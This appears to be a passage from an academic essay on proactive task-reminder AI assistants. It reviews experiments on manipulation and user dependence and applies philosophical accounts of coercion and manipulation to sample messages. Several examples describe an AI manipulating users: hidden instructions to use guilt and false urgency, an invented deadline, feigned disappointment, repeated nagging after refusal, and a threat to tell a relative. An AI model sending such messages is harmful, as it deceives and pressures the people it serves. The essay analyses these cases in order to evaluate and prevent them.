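The same arithmetic is a reason to treat the severe rates in *Who's in Charge?* with care. If the classifiers had wrongly marked 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, those mistakes would make up about two-thirds of the 0.076%. The researchers checked their classifier against human ratings, and more than 95% of its ratings fell within one level of the human one. But that test is lenient on a four-level scale, because it counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. Sharma and colleagues also warn against treating their figures as precise.

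One remedy is to search where pressure is more likely, such as in messages sent after a user has said no. Suppose 1 in 20 of these messages contains pressure. In 1,000 of them, the same detector would flag about 48 of the 50 that contain pressure and 9 or 10 of the 950 harmless ones, so about 83% of its flags would be right. This search would miss any pressure that came before a refusal, including pressure that worked the first time.

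### Experiments that measure whether people move

A judge can identify a guilt appeal in a message but cannot tell whether it works. Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured both whether such appeals appear and whether they work, in nine studies with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India.

Participants first rated their opinion of a public policy, an investment or a health supplement on a scale from 0 to 100. Some then discussed it for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which argued for one side. The control group read cards that made a similarly one-sided case. Afterwards, everyone rated their opinion again and had a chance to act on it, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

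The model had the same hidden goal with both groups of people who talked to it. With the first group, it also had hidden instructions to use manipulative tactics, such as false urgency and appeals to guilt or fear. With the second, it had no instructions to use such tactics and was told not to deceive anyone.

In the policy conversations, a judge found at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3% of replies from the first version and 8.8% from the second, which was given a goal without any mention of tactics. The second figure matters more for task-tracking assistants, because a developer who tells a model only to get the user to finish a task is giving it the same kind of instruction.

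The extra tactics often made no difference. On public policy, both versions moved people more than the cards did on three of the four measures, and the difference between the versions was not significant. In finance, the instruction to manipulate clearly helped on only one measure, strengthening beliefs that people already leaned towards. In health, the version without this instruction was less effective than the cards on that measure.

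Appeals to guilt and fear were correlated with less change in people's beliefs and behaviour, while attacks on other people or groups were correlated with more change in beliefs. The tactics were not randomly assigned to individual conversations, so the model may have used guilt when someone was already resisting. The correlations were also not corrected for multiple comparisons. Still, they raise doubts about tests that rely on simulated users. In CogManip, where GPT-4o played the user, emotional blackmail had the strongest link of any strategy with the user giving in (a correlation of −0.81 with resistance). A language model may be better at playing a person who feels guilty than at predicting how a real person would respond.

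In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, a study of financial and emotional decisions, Sabour and colleagues (2025) make a similar case for using real participants. They say that AI systems playing users lack the changing beliefs, emotions and sense of the stakes that affect how easily people are influenced.

Experiments on people are limited in a different way, because they have to be short and fairly harmless. Akbulut and colleagues could not ethically cause real damage, and their participants used the model only once, having made no promises to it and with no history of missed deadlines. Results also varied by country. In 22 of 24 comparisons, participants in India responded significantly differently from those in Britain or the United States.

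Their outcome measures would also need to change for a task-tracking assistant. An experiment that counted only the forms people filed would record successful pressure as a benefit, so it would have to ask people how the messages felt as well.

### When only the sequence is a problem

Suppose the tax-form user says on Friday that the form will have to wait, and the assistant then sends one message a day:

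- **Saturday:** "Hope your daughter's feeling better. The form's here when you're ready."
- **Sunday:** "Would tonight suit you for the form?"
- **Monday:** "The form is still open."
- **Tuesday:** "Form: not done."

A judge that saw only one of these four messages would find little wrong with it. The assistant sent all four within four days after a refusal, and they became less warm as the user failed to act. The user would feel that change, but a test that scores each message separately cannot detect it.

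Building a standard test for such sequences is hard. Each message depends on the assistant's memory, its scheduler and everything the user has said, so testers have to run the whole product, not just the language model. No two users will receive quite the same series of messages. But Oh and colleagues' ten-day scenarios show that a simulated clock is practical, and testers could add a judge to detect pressure.

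A sequence-level check could score the result by keeping a log for each commitment and looking for patterns across messages. The version below is a proposal, not an existing test.

| What to log | What would raise a flag | A possible innocent explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats after a refusal | A second message about the task with no new information | The user asked for a reminder later |
| Tone after a missed task | Messages that are regularly colder or more reproachful than those after a finished task | The user asked for a strict coach |
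| Deadlines | "Late" or "last chance" when only the user's own target has passed | The message says whose target it was |
| Time of day | Requests that cluster when the user tends to agree but rarely follows through | The user is free only at those hours |

Code could check most of the first and third rows if the assistant stored refusals and official deadlines properly. Tone is harder to check. A judge could rate the warmth of several dozen messages without knowing which ones followed a missed task, and testers could then compare the average for those messages with the average for the rest. This could reveal a difference even if no single message looked bad.

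Testers could simulate the same two weeks twice, with the user declining on Friday in one run and saying nothing in the other. If the assistant sends as many messages in both runs, the refusal had no effect. If it sends more after the refusal, that is a serious failure. Language models' output varies from run to run, so testers would need to repeat each version many times.

*Report on The 1st Workshop on Human-Centered Proactive and Personalized Agents* (2026) supports part of this approach. Its participants called for evaluations of timing and long-term effects, and the research agenda includes "interruption budgets" and explanations of why a message is arriving now. With a log, users could compare those explanations over time. If an assistant gave the same reason four days in a row, the user would have evidence that only the number of messages had changed. But a language model can always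 write a plausible reason, so the log should also record what triggered each message.

Real users' logs would be better evidence than simulations, but they are more private. The software could run the check on the user's device and send the company only the counts. It could also show the user a line such as "Four messages since you said this would have to wait."

A warning alone may not be enough. *AI Watchdog* (2026), a paper on tools that flag manipulation in AI conversations, notes that recognising manipulation does not guarantee resisting it. The software could therefore hold back the fifth message until the user brings up the form again.

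## How dependence is detected in users

A message log can show that an assistant kept asking about a tax form after the user said no. But the log covers only the days when the assistant was running, so it isn't enough to tell whether the user could still keep track of a deadline alone.

Heavy use is also a poor indicator of dependence, because someone who consults an assistant twenty times a day may cope well when it breaks down. Someone who gets only one message every Sunday may rely on it enough to have stopped checking their diary.

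Suppose a user meets 9 deadlines out of 10 with the assistant, and only 6 out of 10 in the month after switching it off. That looks like dependence, but it may only show that the assistant was useful. Let A be how well the user does with the assistant, W how well they do after losing it, and N how well the same person would have done if they had never had it. The fall has two parts:

**A − W = (A − N) + (N − W)**

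Suppose a user meets 9 of 10 deadlines with the assistant and 6 of 10 after they stop using it. Whether they have become dependent is measured by how far they have fallen below the number they met before they started using it. If they met 6 before, they have lost only the assistant's benefit and are not dependent. If they met 8, the assistant was adding only one deadline in ten, and the user now misses two that they would once have met unaided.

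Researchers cannot observe N for a person who has had the assistant, so they have to estimate it from a randomly assigned group that never has one, as the vocabulary trial with schoolchildren did for reminders. A user's record from before they had the assistant is a weaker substitute, because a new job or baby can also change how many deadlines they meet.

The formula covers only performance, so it misses people who want to stop using the assistant and can't.

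### What questionnaires can measure

The cheapest way to detect dependence is to ask users about it. Many questionnaires adapt ideas from addiction research, such as withdrawal and loss of control, but not every idea from that research fits AI use. The developers of the Generative AI Dependency Scale, described in *Adaptation and validation of the generative AI dependency scale*, left out tolerance, the need for increasing amounts of something. A person who uses AI more each month may simply have found more uses for it.

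Tran and colleagues reviewed five such questionnaires and found that they usually combine different kinds of reliance in one score. Someone who uses a chatbot to save time and someone who uses it because they are lonely could therefore get similar results. Tran, El-Haj and colleagues (2026), in *Developing and Validating the Spanish Version of the Large Language Models Dependency*, tested a scale called LLM-D12 that separates the two. People rate twelve statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 6 (strongly agree):

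- **Instrumental dependency** (six statements) is practical. One reads "Without it, I feel less confident when making decisions."
- **Relationship dependency** (six statements) is emotional. One reads "I interact with it as if it were a genuine companion."

Answers from 386 Spanish users fitted this division, as did earlier answers in English and Arabic. Coşkun Aslan, Uncular and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptation and Validation of the Turkish Version of the Large Language Model*, confirmed the division with 387 people in Turkey after dropping one statement. Such validation shows that people answer the statements consistently and that the two parts measure different things, but not that high scorers do worse without AI. Tran and colleagues say that dependency, as they define it, need not mean that anything is wrong.

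The scale would also need new statements for a task-tracking assistant. Four of its six practical statements concern decisions, and none concerns remembering commitments. "I no longer check my diary, because it will tell me" would come closer to measuring that kind of dependence.

Another questionnaire, AIDep-22, measures emotional, functional and cognitive dependence and loss of control separately. According to *AI anxiety and AI dependence among undergraduates*, one item describes having tried to cut down but never succeeding for long. This is the most direct item about being unable to stop, but it misses anyone who has never tried.

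Scores on dependence questionnaires don't always match people's own view of whether they are dependent. Milton, Ajmani and colleagues (2026) surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least weekly, in *Always Want to Use it for Everything*. 74 of them said they felt dependent, but this group's overall scores were on the "disagree" side of every dependence scale in the survey. Their typical response to "I rely too much on AI chatbots" was 2 on a scale from 1 to 4.

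Users described turning to AI out of habit, using it to save effort, and relying on it instead of thinking for themselves, a pattern less dramatic than addiction. One programmer had noticed their coding skills fading as they spent more time reviewing code and less time writing it. People who felt dependent typically used chatbots several times a day, compared with several times a week for the others, but the length of their sessions did not differ significantly. An assistant that sends many short messages could fit this pattern without any long sessions.

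Either the scales miss a real kind of dependence or some of these young people mistook frequent use for dependence. Milton and colleagues did not test anyone's abilities, so we cannot tell which from the survey. To answer accurately, people would have to know N, how they would be doing if they had never used AI, and they can only guess. *Personalized GenAI coaching and self-regulation in L2 writing across a nine-week active-control* similarly warns that changes in dependency scores on its own questionnaire do not establish how well students write unaided.

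### Emotional dependence over a month

The best-known study of dependence on a general chatbot relied on questionnaires. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI in which 981 adults used ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day over 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to nine groups, each combining a mode (text, neutral voice or more expressive voice) with a type of topic (personal, practical or freely chosen).

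Emotional dependence here meant distress at being apart from the chatbot and a feeling of needing it. Most people had little of either. After a week, the average dependence score was 1.45 on a scale from 1 to 5. People who spent more time with ChatGPT each day ended the month with higher dependence scores, more loneliness and less contact with other people.

This is a correlation, because the researchers did not assign anyone to long or short use. Time with the chatbot may have made people attached, or people who were becoming attached may have used it longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it cannot show what would have happened without one. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a companion paper by Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), shows that the researchers first measured dependence at the end of week 1, after any early change had already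 happened. Of the 2,539 people they recruited, 39% finished.

The randomised comparisons are more informative about cause, but they are hard to interpret. Among people who spent the same amount of time chatting, those who used either the neutral or the expressive voice were less dependent than those who typed. But the voices also led people to chat for longer, at 5.6 minutes a day for the neutral voice and 6.2 for the expressive one, compared with 4.4 for text. If extra time increases dependence, comparing people who spent equal time hides part of the harm a voice could do.

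Among people who chatted for longer, emotional dependence rose more steeply with time in the group given practical topics, such as budgeting, than in the group that chose its own topics. A task-tracking assistant could therefore produce some attachment even if it talked only about tasks.

Phang and colleagues also followed about 6,000 heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode for up to three months. Software checked their conversations for emotional signs, such as pet names, and the researchers fitted a straight line to each person's results over time. For most people the signs stayed level or became rarer, but in a small group they became more common. The researchers could not tell whether the chatbot or events in people's lives had caused the rise.

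Tracking individuals over months is valuable because dependence may develop slowly, and averages would hide the small group of users who become dependent. But it detects only changes that show up in conversation, so it would miss a user who stops checking their diary.

### Taking the AI away after a short task

Researchers can test what people can do without an AI by removing it. Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) did this in three experiments with 1,222 Americans, reported in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*. In each experiment, some participants had a GPT-5 assistant beside the problems, while a control group had none. The assistant already had the solutions, so participants could get one just by typing "answer?". The researchers then removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

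| Experiment | People analysed | Problems before removal | Solved afterwards: lost AI / never had it | Skipped afterwards: lost AI / never had it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Fractions | 305 | 12 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| 2. Fractions, improved design | 585 | 11 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| 3. Reading comprehension | 168 | 5 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

In all three experiments, people who had lost the AI solved significantly fewer problems than people who never had it. They also skipped more problems, which Liu and colleagues take as a sign of giving up, though the difference in skipping in the second experiment could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Comparing these two groups is the right way to detect dependence because the control group provides an estimate of N.

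The 17-point gap in the first experiment is probably too large. The researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than 3 of the first 12 problems, but weak participants in the AI group could pass that test by asking the AI for the answers. They excluded 26% of the control group and only 3% of the AI group, which left more weak participants in the AI group. In the second experiment, they screened people with an unaided test beforehand. The two groups then lost similar shares of participants, and the gap shrank to 6 points.

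The second experiment also gave the control group a sidebar with worked solutions they had already seen, then took it away, so that both groups were interrupted. But losing a helper that gives you every answer is probably more annoying than losing a page of old solutions. Participants received the same pay whatever they scored, so those who were annoyed had little reason to try. Researchers can reduce this problem by paying for correct answers, as *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* (2026) did for its questions without AI.

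How people used the assistant seemed to matter. In the second experiment, 61% of the AI group said they had mainly asked for answers, and they solved 65% of the final problems. Those who had asked for hints solved 76%, about the same as the control group's 77%. This doesn't show that hints are harmless, because people chose how to use the assistant. The 37 who said they had not used it solved 89%, even though they had worked alone like the control group. They were probably more able or more determined to begin with, and the same may be true of people who asked for hints.

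Wu, Belem and Fu (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the cost of asking for help with logic puzzles. When help cost less, participants asked for it more often. Those who asked did worse once help was removed, and predictions based on their assisted scores overestimated how well they would do alone. A company would make the same mistake if it judged its users' independence by how many tasks they completed with the assistant on.

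The same kind of test can also show a lasting gain. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to learn about a technical subject and write an essay on it. Half could use AI. All then immediately took a test without any aids. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher than the rest, who averaged 56.3%. A week later they were still 3.9 points ahead. W was therefore higher than N in the formula, which is the opposite of dependence.

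Most of the students who used AI had it explain things. The few who mainly had it write for them handed in better essays at first, but they had lost that advantage when they wrote without help a week later. This fits the results on direct answers, but the evidence is again weakened because students chose how to use the AI.

These experiments concern skills that people practise by solving or writing something. Explaining a tax rule may leave the user better informed, but an assistant that remembers the deadline does all the remembering for them. Liu and colleagues also gave people only 10 to 15 minutes with the assistant and tested them immediately after removing it, so the researchers do not know whether the effect would last until the next day or grow with months of use.

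### Four weeks of help with fake news

Rani, Danry and colleagues (2026), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment*, repeatedly tested participants without AI help over a month. In weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether four news items, each a headline with a picture, were real or fake. They discussed the items with a chatbot that argued for the correct answer, judged them again, and then judged new items without the chatbot.

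Participants' accuracy rose by about 21 points with the chatbot. Their accuracy on the new items that followed was 15.3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0. They became worse at spotting fakes, while their accuracy on real items barely changed.

The judgements people made at the start of each session, before any help, are a better test of lasting harm. By week 4, these judgements were 6.8 points less accurate than in week 0, but the 95% confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 points to a rise of 1.7. People may therefore have relied on the chatbot for the rest of the session and largely recovered by the next one. They may also just have been tired, since the unaided items came at the end of a 40-minute session.

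The decline after using AI is a reason for concern, but the study had no group that did the same tasks without AI, so it can't show how much of the decline AI caused. People working without AI might also have declined, through boredom or because later items happened to be harder. Only 67 of the 105 recruits remained in the analysis, and each judged just four new items per session.

Asking users is not enough to detect dependence, as a study by Rani and colleagues illustrates. They classed 18 of the 67 participants as "progressive learners", who began as sceptics and came to trust the AI, often saying it had taught them to spot false information. The group's unaided accuracy had not improved on either measure.

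### Going without AI for two weeks

In the longest removal experiment so far, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (*AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, 2026) recruited 625 Americans who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day, mostly for practical purposes. They randomly assigned 306 to give up AI assistants for fourteen days and 319 to give them up for one day. A browser extension blocked 36 AI sites and checked each participant's ChatGPT account for messages sent from any device.

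| Outcome | Fourteen days compared with one |
|---|---|
| Loneliness during the two weeks | 0.10 standard deviations lower |
| Frequency of meeting people in person | 0.18 higher |
| Daily time spent working | No significant difference |
| Loneliness two weeks after the end | 0.16 lower |
| Felt competence and autonomy two weeks after the end | 0.18 higher for each |

Loneliness fell slightly, enough to move an average person from the 50th percentile of the group to about the 46th. Some participants said they had asked friends, relatives or colleagues things they would normally have asked a chatbot. Loneliness fell further among people who had had a ChatGPT account for longer, but people's usual daily time on it made no difference.

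In a study by Zhao and colleagues, people went without AI for two weeks, worked the same hours and later felt more capable. This does not rule out dependence, because the study did not measure what people got done. Someone who needed three hours for a report that used to take one could have kept the same hours by dropping other work.

The result for competence is also easy to misread as a measure of how well people performed without AI. The groups did not differ significantly in competence at the end of the two weeks that one of them spent without it. The difference appeared two weeks later, when people could use AI again. Those who had gone without it may have learned that they could manage, or felt proud of having finished a challenge.

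The comparison group got its assistants back after a day. The trial therefore compares having AI with losing it, which is A − W in the formula. No group shows how these people would have fared if they had never used ChatGPT, so the trial cannot separate dependence from lost benefit.

Participants had also agreed in advance to stop using AI for $40 a week. People who could not face a week without it would have refused, and they are the people a study of dependence most needs. The fourteen-day group received an $80 bonus for complying and the one-day group received $5.71, which may be why 26% of the one-day group had dropped out by the end, compared with 14% of the fourteen-day group. Of the 263 people who completed the fourteen-day arm, the researchers counted 49 as having used AI or otherwise broken the rules. A few of them may have been unable to stop, but someone who used AI to meet a deadline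 would be recorded the same way.

The trial is fair evidence that most of the regular users who took part can stop for two weeks if someone pays them. It doesn't show whether they would stop because they wanted to, with no bonus and the assistant one tap away.

### A proposed trial for task-tracking assistants

The trial proposed below would combine the strengths of these studies. It would include a group that never has the assistant, follow the other participants through months of ordinary use, and then remove the assistant for long enough that they can readjust.

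The researchers would recruit adults who want help with their commitments but have never used a task-tracking assistant, and randomly assign each to one of three groups.

| Arm | Months 1 to 3 | Month 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Constant | A reminder for every commitment | No reminders |
| Fading | Every commitment in month 1, half in month 2, a quarter in month 3 | No reminders |
| None | No reminders | No reminders |

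Everyone would record commitments in the same app, which would then hide them, because a visible list is itself a reminder. People could keep using their own diaries and calendars, as they would without the assistant. The researchers would tell the fading group its schedule and warn everyone before month 4. The trial would exclude medicines, and for something like a tax form the app would send one alert before the official deadline to help people avoid a fine.

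The main result would be the share of commitments people finish on time in month 4. Subtracting the constant arm's share from the none arm's gives the estimate of N − W. If the none arm finished 60% and the constant arm 52%, dependence would have lowered on-time completion by 8 percentage points. The fading arm would show whether gradual withdrawal reduces that loss. Weekly figures would show whether the gap closes as people return to their old routines or persists to the end of the month.

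People with an assistant may take on more or harder commitments than people without one, so the researchers would also set everyone the same ten small tasks each month, such as sending a photo of their electricity meter on a particular day. The photo would prove that they had done the task.

**Tasks remembered unaided.** Someone can remember a task but not start it until a message arrives. To distinguish this from forgetting, the researchers would phone each person twice in month 4, without notice, ask what they had to do in the next seven days, and compare the answers with the hidden record. More calls would spoil the measurement, since the question prompts people to think about their tasks. If the constant arm remembered as much as the none arm but finished less, its members would have lost the habit of starting tasks without being prompted.

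**Willingness to switch off.** At the end of month 4, everyone would be entitled to a free month of the assistant with constant reminders. Each person would name the smallest payment they would accept to go without it, and the researchers would draw a price at random. If the price was at least as high as the person's figure, they would receive that price and give up the assistant for the month. Otherwise they would keep the assistant. Naming too high a figure could only make them miss a deal they would have liked, and naming too low a figure could only commit them to one they would regret, so they would have a reason to be honest.

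A high figure shows that someone values the assistant, which may be sensible. The researchers would therefore also ask participants whether they would rather manage without it. They would leave those who said yes out of the draw and give them the assistant with its off switch. Anyone who wanted it off but kept turning it back on would meet the other half of the definition of dependence, regardless of their performance.

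The trial would have to be large. Suppose people's completion rates typically vary by 20 percentage points around the average (the standard deviation), and the researchers want an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of 5 points at the usual 5% significance level. The number needed in each arm is approximately

**2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 20² / 5² ≈ 251**

If a fifth of participants drop out, as in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, the researchers would have to recruit about 314 per arm, or 942 in all. To detect a difference of 10 points, they would need only a quarter as many.

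Researchers should pay participants the same amount in every arm, whether or not they go without reminders. Some participants will find month 4 intolerable and install another assistant. The researchers should keep measuring them and count them in their original arm, because excluding them would remove some of the clearest cases of dependence from the results.

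## Where helpful persistence ends and manipulation or coercion begins

Even if a withdrawal trial found that months of reminders left people as able to manage alone as before, some of those reminders might have been wrong to send, perhaps because they were untrue or continued after the user had said no. Philosophers have long argued about which kinds of influence are legitimate, but they have mostly considered influence between people.

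Consider a user who tells their assistant on Monday, "I will call my brother by Friday, and don't let me off." Friday passes and they haven't called. The assistant could then send any of these messages:

- **Plain reminder:** "You planned to call your brother by Friday."
- **Question about obstacles:** "Is anything making it hard to call him?"
- **Quotation:** "On Monday you wrote, 'Don't let me off.'"
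- **Disappointment:** "I'm disappointed that you haven't called."
- **Invented deadline:** "Tonight's your last chance, because he's travelling from tomorrow." The brother has no travel plans.
- **Repeat:** "Have you called your brother yet?", sent the day after the user replied "Drop it."
- **Threat:** "Call him by eight or I'll tell your sister you broke your word."

Unlike the tax-form user, who never asked for a reminder, this user asked the assistant to be persistent, which gives it an unusually good reason to keep writing. But few people would think the request covers telling the sister.

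### Threats and baselines

Robert Nozick's influential 1969 account of coercion is based on the difference between a threat, which is a proposal to make someone worse off if they refuse, and an offer, which is a proposal to make them better off if they agree. An assistant that says "Call him by eight or I'll tell your sister" is making a threat. "Once you've called him, I'll find you a film for tonight" is an offer, but if the assistant normally finds the user a film every night, it is a threat, because refusing would leave the user worse off than usual.

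E-International Relations' *Can Offers Ever Restrict Freedom?* explains that, on Nozick's account, a threat must also succeed to count as coercion. If the user ignores the message about the sister, the assistant has threatened them without coercing them.

The film example shows why "worse off" needs a point of comparison, which philosophers call the baseline. The choice of baseline can change whether a proposal counts as an offer or a threat. Suppose the assistant has been sending the sister a weekly list of the user's missed tasks without permission. It now proposes to leave the phone call off this week's list if the user makes the call by eight. This is an offer compared with what the user has come to expect, but a threat compared with how the assistant ought to behave, which is to send no list at all.

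Nozick considered both a predicted and a moral baseline. Alan Wertheimer defended a moral one in 1987, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Coercion* adds that he thought several baselines were useful, depending on what was at issue. The moral baseline seems safer for assistants, because a company can change what its users expect by treating them badly for long enough, and its threats would then count as offers under a predicted baseline.

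Harry Frankfurt had a different objection to using the expected course of events. In an example from the course handout *Coercion* (2026), a merchant who raises his prices leaves his customers worse off, but he is only making them a poorer offer. Similarly, if a company doubled the price of an assistant, users who depended on it might have little real choice about paying. That would be a serious problem, but on Frankfurt's view the company would not have threatened them.

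### Whether open nagging is manipulation

Only the last of the seven messages is a threat. The others are at most manipulation, and philosophers disagree much more about what counts as manipulation than about what counts as a threat. Robert Noggle's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018, revised March 2026) groups most accounts of manipulation under three ideas: bypassing reason, trickery and pressure.

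Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum gave one version of the first idea in 2019, when they defined manipulation as "hidden influence", meaning influence that people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. This definition fits an assistant that waits until late on Sunday to mention the brother because its records show that the user gives in when tired, but it does not fit the repeat after "Drop it", because the user can see what the assistant is doing.

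Noggle regards this as a problem for the account, since people commonly count nagging and guilt trips as manipulation. Some philosophers reply that only the manipulator's intention has to be hidden. But when a teenager nags for a new phone, the parent knows what the teenager wants. Nagging by an assistant may be less transparent, because the user can tell that the reminders are meant to get them to call, but not whether the company chose daily repetition because it brings people back to the app.

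Other philosophers say that manipulation bypasses or distorts a person's reasoning, whether or not the person notices. Interpreted strictly, this definition covers little besides subliminal advertising, but if it covers every influence that isn't a rational argument, then someone who dresses smartly for a job interview is manipulating the interviewer.

According to trickery accounts, a manipulator gets someone to adopt a faulty state of mind, such as a false belief or an emotion that does not suit the situation. The invented deadline is a clear case. A guilt trip also qualifies if it produces more guilt than the situation deserves. Open nagging usually involves no trick, although Michael Cholbi has suggested that wearing down people's resistance can lead them to form intentions that don't reflect their considered values.

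Nagging fits most easily into pressure-based accounts of manipulation. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that they will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. The patient isn't convinced that taking it is best, but agrees because it is awkward to resist. Faden, Beauchamp and King classify this as manipulation because the doctor has neither persuaded nor coerced the patient.

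Marcia Baron's 2003 paper on manipulativeness focuses on the character of the person exerting the influence. She treats manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and how far someone tries to influence others. The opposite vice is failing to speak up, for example when a drunk guest is about to drive home. This suits the phone-call case, where an assistant that agreed on Monday not to let the user off would also fail them by never mentioning the brother.

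Noggle's own account, from 2025, treats manipulation as getting someone to make a mistake. Pressure manipulates people when it makes them act against their better judgement. Repeating the message is therefore not manipulation if the user still thinks they should call and is only putting it off, because the nagging helps them do what they judge best. The same words do manipulate a user who has decided to wait until a family argument cools down but calls early just to stop the messages. The assistant often cannot tell whether a user is putting off the call or has decided to wait.

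| Account | What makes influence manipulative | Is the open repeat manipulation? |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden influence | The person can't easily notice it | No, although its purpose may be hidden |
| Bypassing reason | It avoids the person's reasoning | No on a strict reading, yes on a loose one |
| Trickery | It produces a false belief or an unsuitable emotion | Only if it causes excessive guilt or distorts the user's intentions |
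| Pressure | It makes refusal costly, short of coercion | Yes |
| Mistake | It leads the person into a mistake | Only if the user gives in against their better judgement |
| Vice of excess | It goes too far in trying to influence someone | Yes, if the user has good reason to want it to stop |

The disagreement matters in practice because a company that defined manipulation as hidden influence could let its assistant nag people all day and truthfully report that it never manipulates anyone. Anne Barnhill argues that, for many practical purposes, agreeing on a definition matters less than identifying the feature of an influence that people object to and asking whether that feature is a problem.

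### Testing the seven messages

The accounts above suggest five such features, which a developer could check with these questions:

- **Authorisation:** did the user agree to this kind of message?
- **Truth:** is it accurate, and does it leave an accurate impression?
- **Aim:** does it serve something the user wants, or something the company wants?
- **Stopping:** can the user end the messages in one step without losing other help?
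- **Cost of refusal:** what does the user suffer by saying no?

The table applies them to the phone call. It assumes that the assistant normally stops when the user tells it to.

| Message | Authorised | True | Aim served | Easy to stop | Cost of refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | Yes | Yes | User's | Yes | Almost none |
| Question about obstacles | Probably | Makes no claim | User's | Yes | Having to explain or decline |
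| Quotation | Yes | Yes, if nothing has changed | User's | Yes | Some guilt |
| Disappointment | Not clearly | Doubtful | Unclear | Yes | Guilt towards the assistant |
| Invented deadline | No | No | User's at best | Yes | Fear of losing a chance |
| Repeat after "Drop it" | Disputed | Makes no claim | Unclear | No | Having to refuse again |
| Threat | No | Perhaps | Not clearly the user's | No | Embarrassment and lost privacy |

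The plain reminder passes every test, but the question about obstacles may be more useful because the assistant doesn't know why the user missed Friday. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the same problem in *Combodied Agents*, with an older person who misses a dose of medicine. The person may have forgotten, be confused, have side effects or have deliberately refused the drug, and another reminder won't show which. Similarly, the user may have forgotten, be dreading an argument with their brother or have changed their mind. A reminder helps only if they forgot. Because the question asks for an explanation, the assistant should accept "I'd rather not say" as an answer.

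Users may feel guilty when an assistant quotes their own words back to them, but the guilt has some basis because they did write those words. *Claude's Constitution*, Anthropic's description of how its models should behave, allows appeals to emotion that are "accurate and relevant". An accurate quotation can still mislead if it leaves out context. Suppose a user wrote on Monday that they would call their brother, then explained on Thursday that he was in hospital and too ill to talk. Quoting only Monday's message would make the missed call look like a broken promise.

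Nobody knows whether a language model has anything like disappointment, so a developer has no good grounds for letting an assistant say "I'm disappointed" to get a user to make a phone call. The claim also invites the user to feel guilty about hurting something that may have no feelings. It would be different if the user had asked for a stern coach who acts disappointed. Askell and Carlsmith distinguish sincere assertions from performative ones, which both sides know are not the speaker's own view, and a role the user has requested would be performative.

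The invented deadline is unacceptable even if it gets the user to call and they are glad they did. Noggle discusses a harder case, in which Tonya has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend manipulates her into keeping to her decision. This may be justified overall, but an honest way to help her would still have been better. According to Massimo Renzo, this is because the friend wants Tonya to achieve her own goal but does not treat her as free to choose whether and how to pursue it. Calling a brother is far less urgent, and the assistant can still try many honest messages.

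Some of these tests matter more than others. A false deadline or a threat is enough to rule out a message, but discomfort at refusing is not, because almost any reminder of a broken promise is a little uncomfortable. The user's authorisation can make a blunt message acceptable, but only if the user had that kind of bluntness in mind.

A developer may object that no one intended the assistant to manipulate anybody, and that training may simply have favoured the disappointed wording. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article considers a similar algorithm, which tries out notifications and keeps the ones that work. Some philosophers would say that without intent, the algorithm can only do something like manipulation. Michael Klenk is stricter and counts influence as manipulative when the influencer doesn't care whether it gives the person good reasons. The user receives the same message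 either way, so the tests are still useful to a developer who wouldn't call it manipulation.

### When the user asked for no way out

A user who tells an assistant "Don't let me off" is making a small precommitment, a step people take now to limit what they can do later. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without steering towards them. He had his crew tie him to the mast and told them to ignore him if he begged for release. The crew were right to ignore him, so perhaps the assistant should also ignore the user who later says "Drop it".

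Ulysses' instructions were much more specific than the user's. He named the method, predicted what he would say, and would be free once the ship had passed. The user on Monday didn't say how the assistant should pursue them or for how long. They presumably expected to feel reluctant, but not to learn on Saturday that their brother had insulted their daughter. The precommitment was meant to overcome reluctance, but the insult is a new reason that the user hadn't considered on Monday.

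Thomas Hobbes argued in *Leviathan* that someone bound only to himself is not bound, because whoever can bind can also release. If a user plans to call their brother and he isn't expecting the call, the user has made a promise only to themselves and can cancel it. But if every cancellation takes effect immediately, precommitment fails just when people want it to work.

A rough calculation, with invented numbers, suggests a compromise. Suppose 60% of users who say "Drop it" after a request like this are feeling the reluctance they foresaw, and the other 40% have really changed their minds. If the assistant asks again, half of the reluctant users refuse a second time, as do 95% of those who have changed their minds. Among people who have refused twice, the share who are merely reluctant is then

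**0.6 × 0.5 / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.95) ≈ 44%**

After a third refusal, the share falls to about 29%. If bothering someone who has changed their mind does as much harm as helping a reluctant person does good, the assistant should write again only while the share is above 50%. That allows one more message after "Drop it" and then none. Without the request on Monday, the share would probably start much lower, and the assistant should stop at the first refusal.

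If the assistant sends an extra message after the user tells it to stop, the message should acknowledge that request, which "Have you called your brother yet?" does not do. The assistant could instead say, "On Monday you asked me not to let you off. Shall I stop for good, or try once more tomorrow?" This lets the user decide which of their two instructions counts. Better still, the assistant could ask on Monday what it should do if the user later tells it to stop.

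### Staking money on a promise

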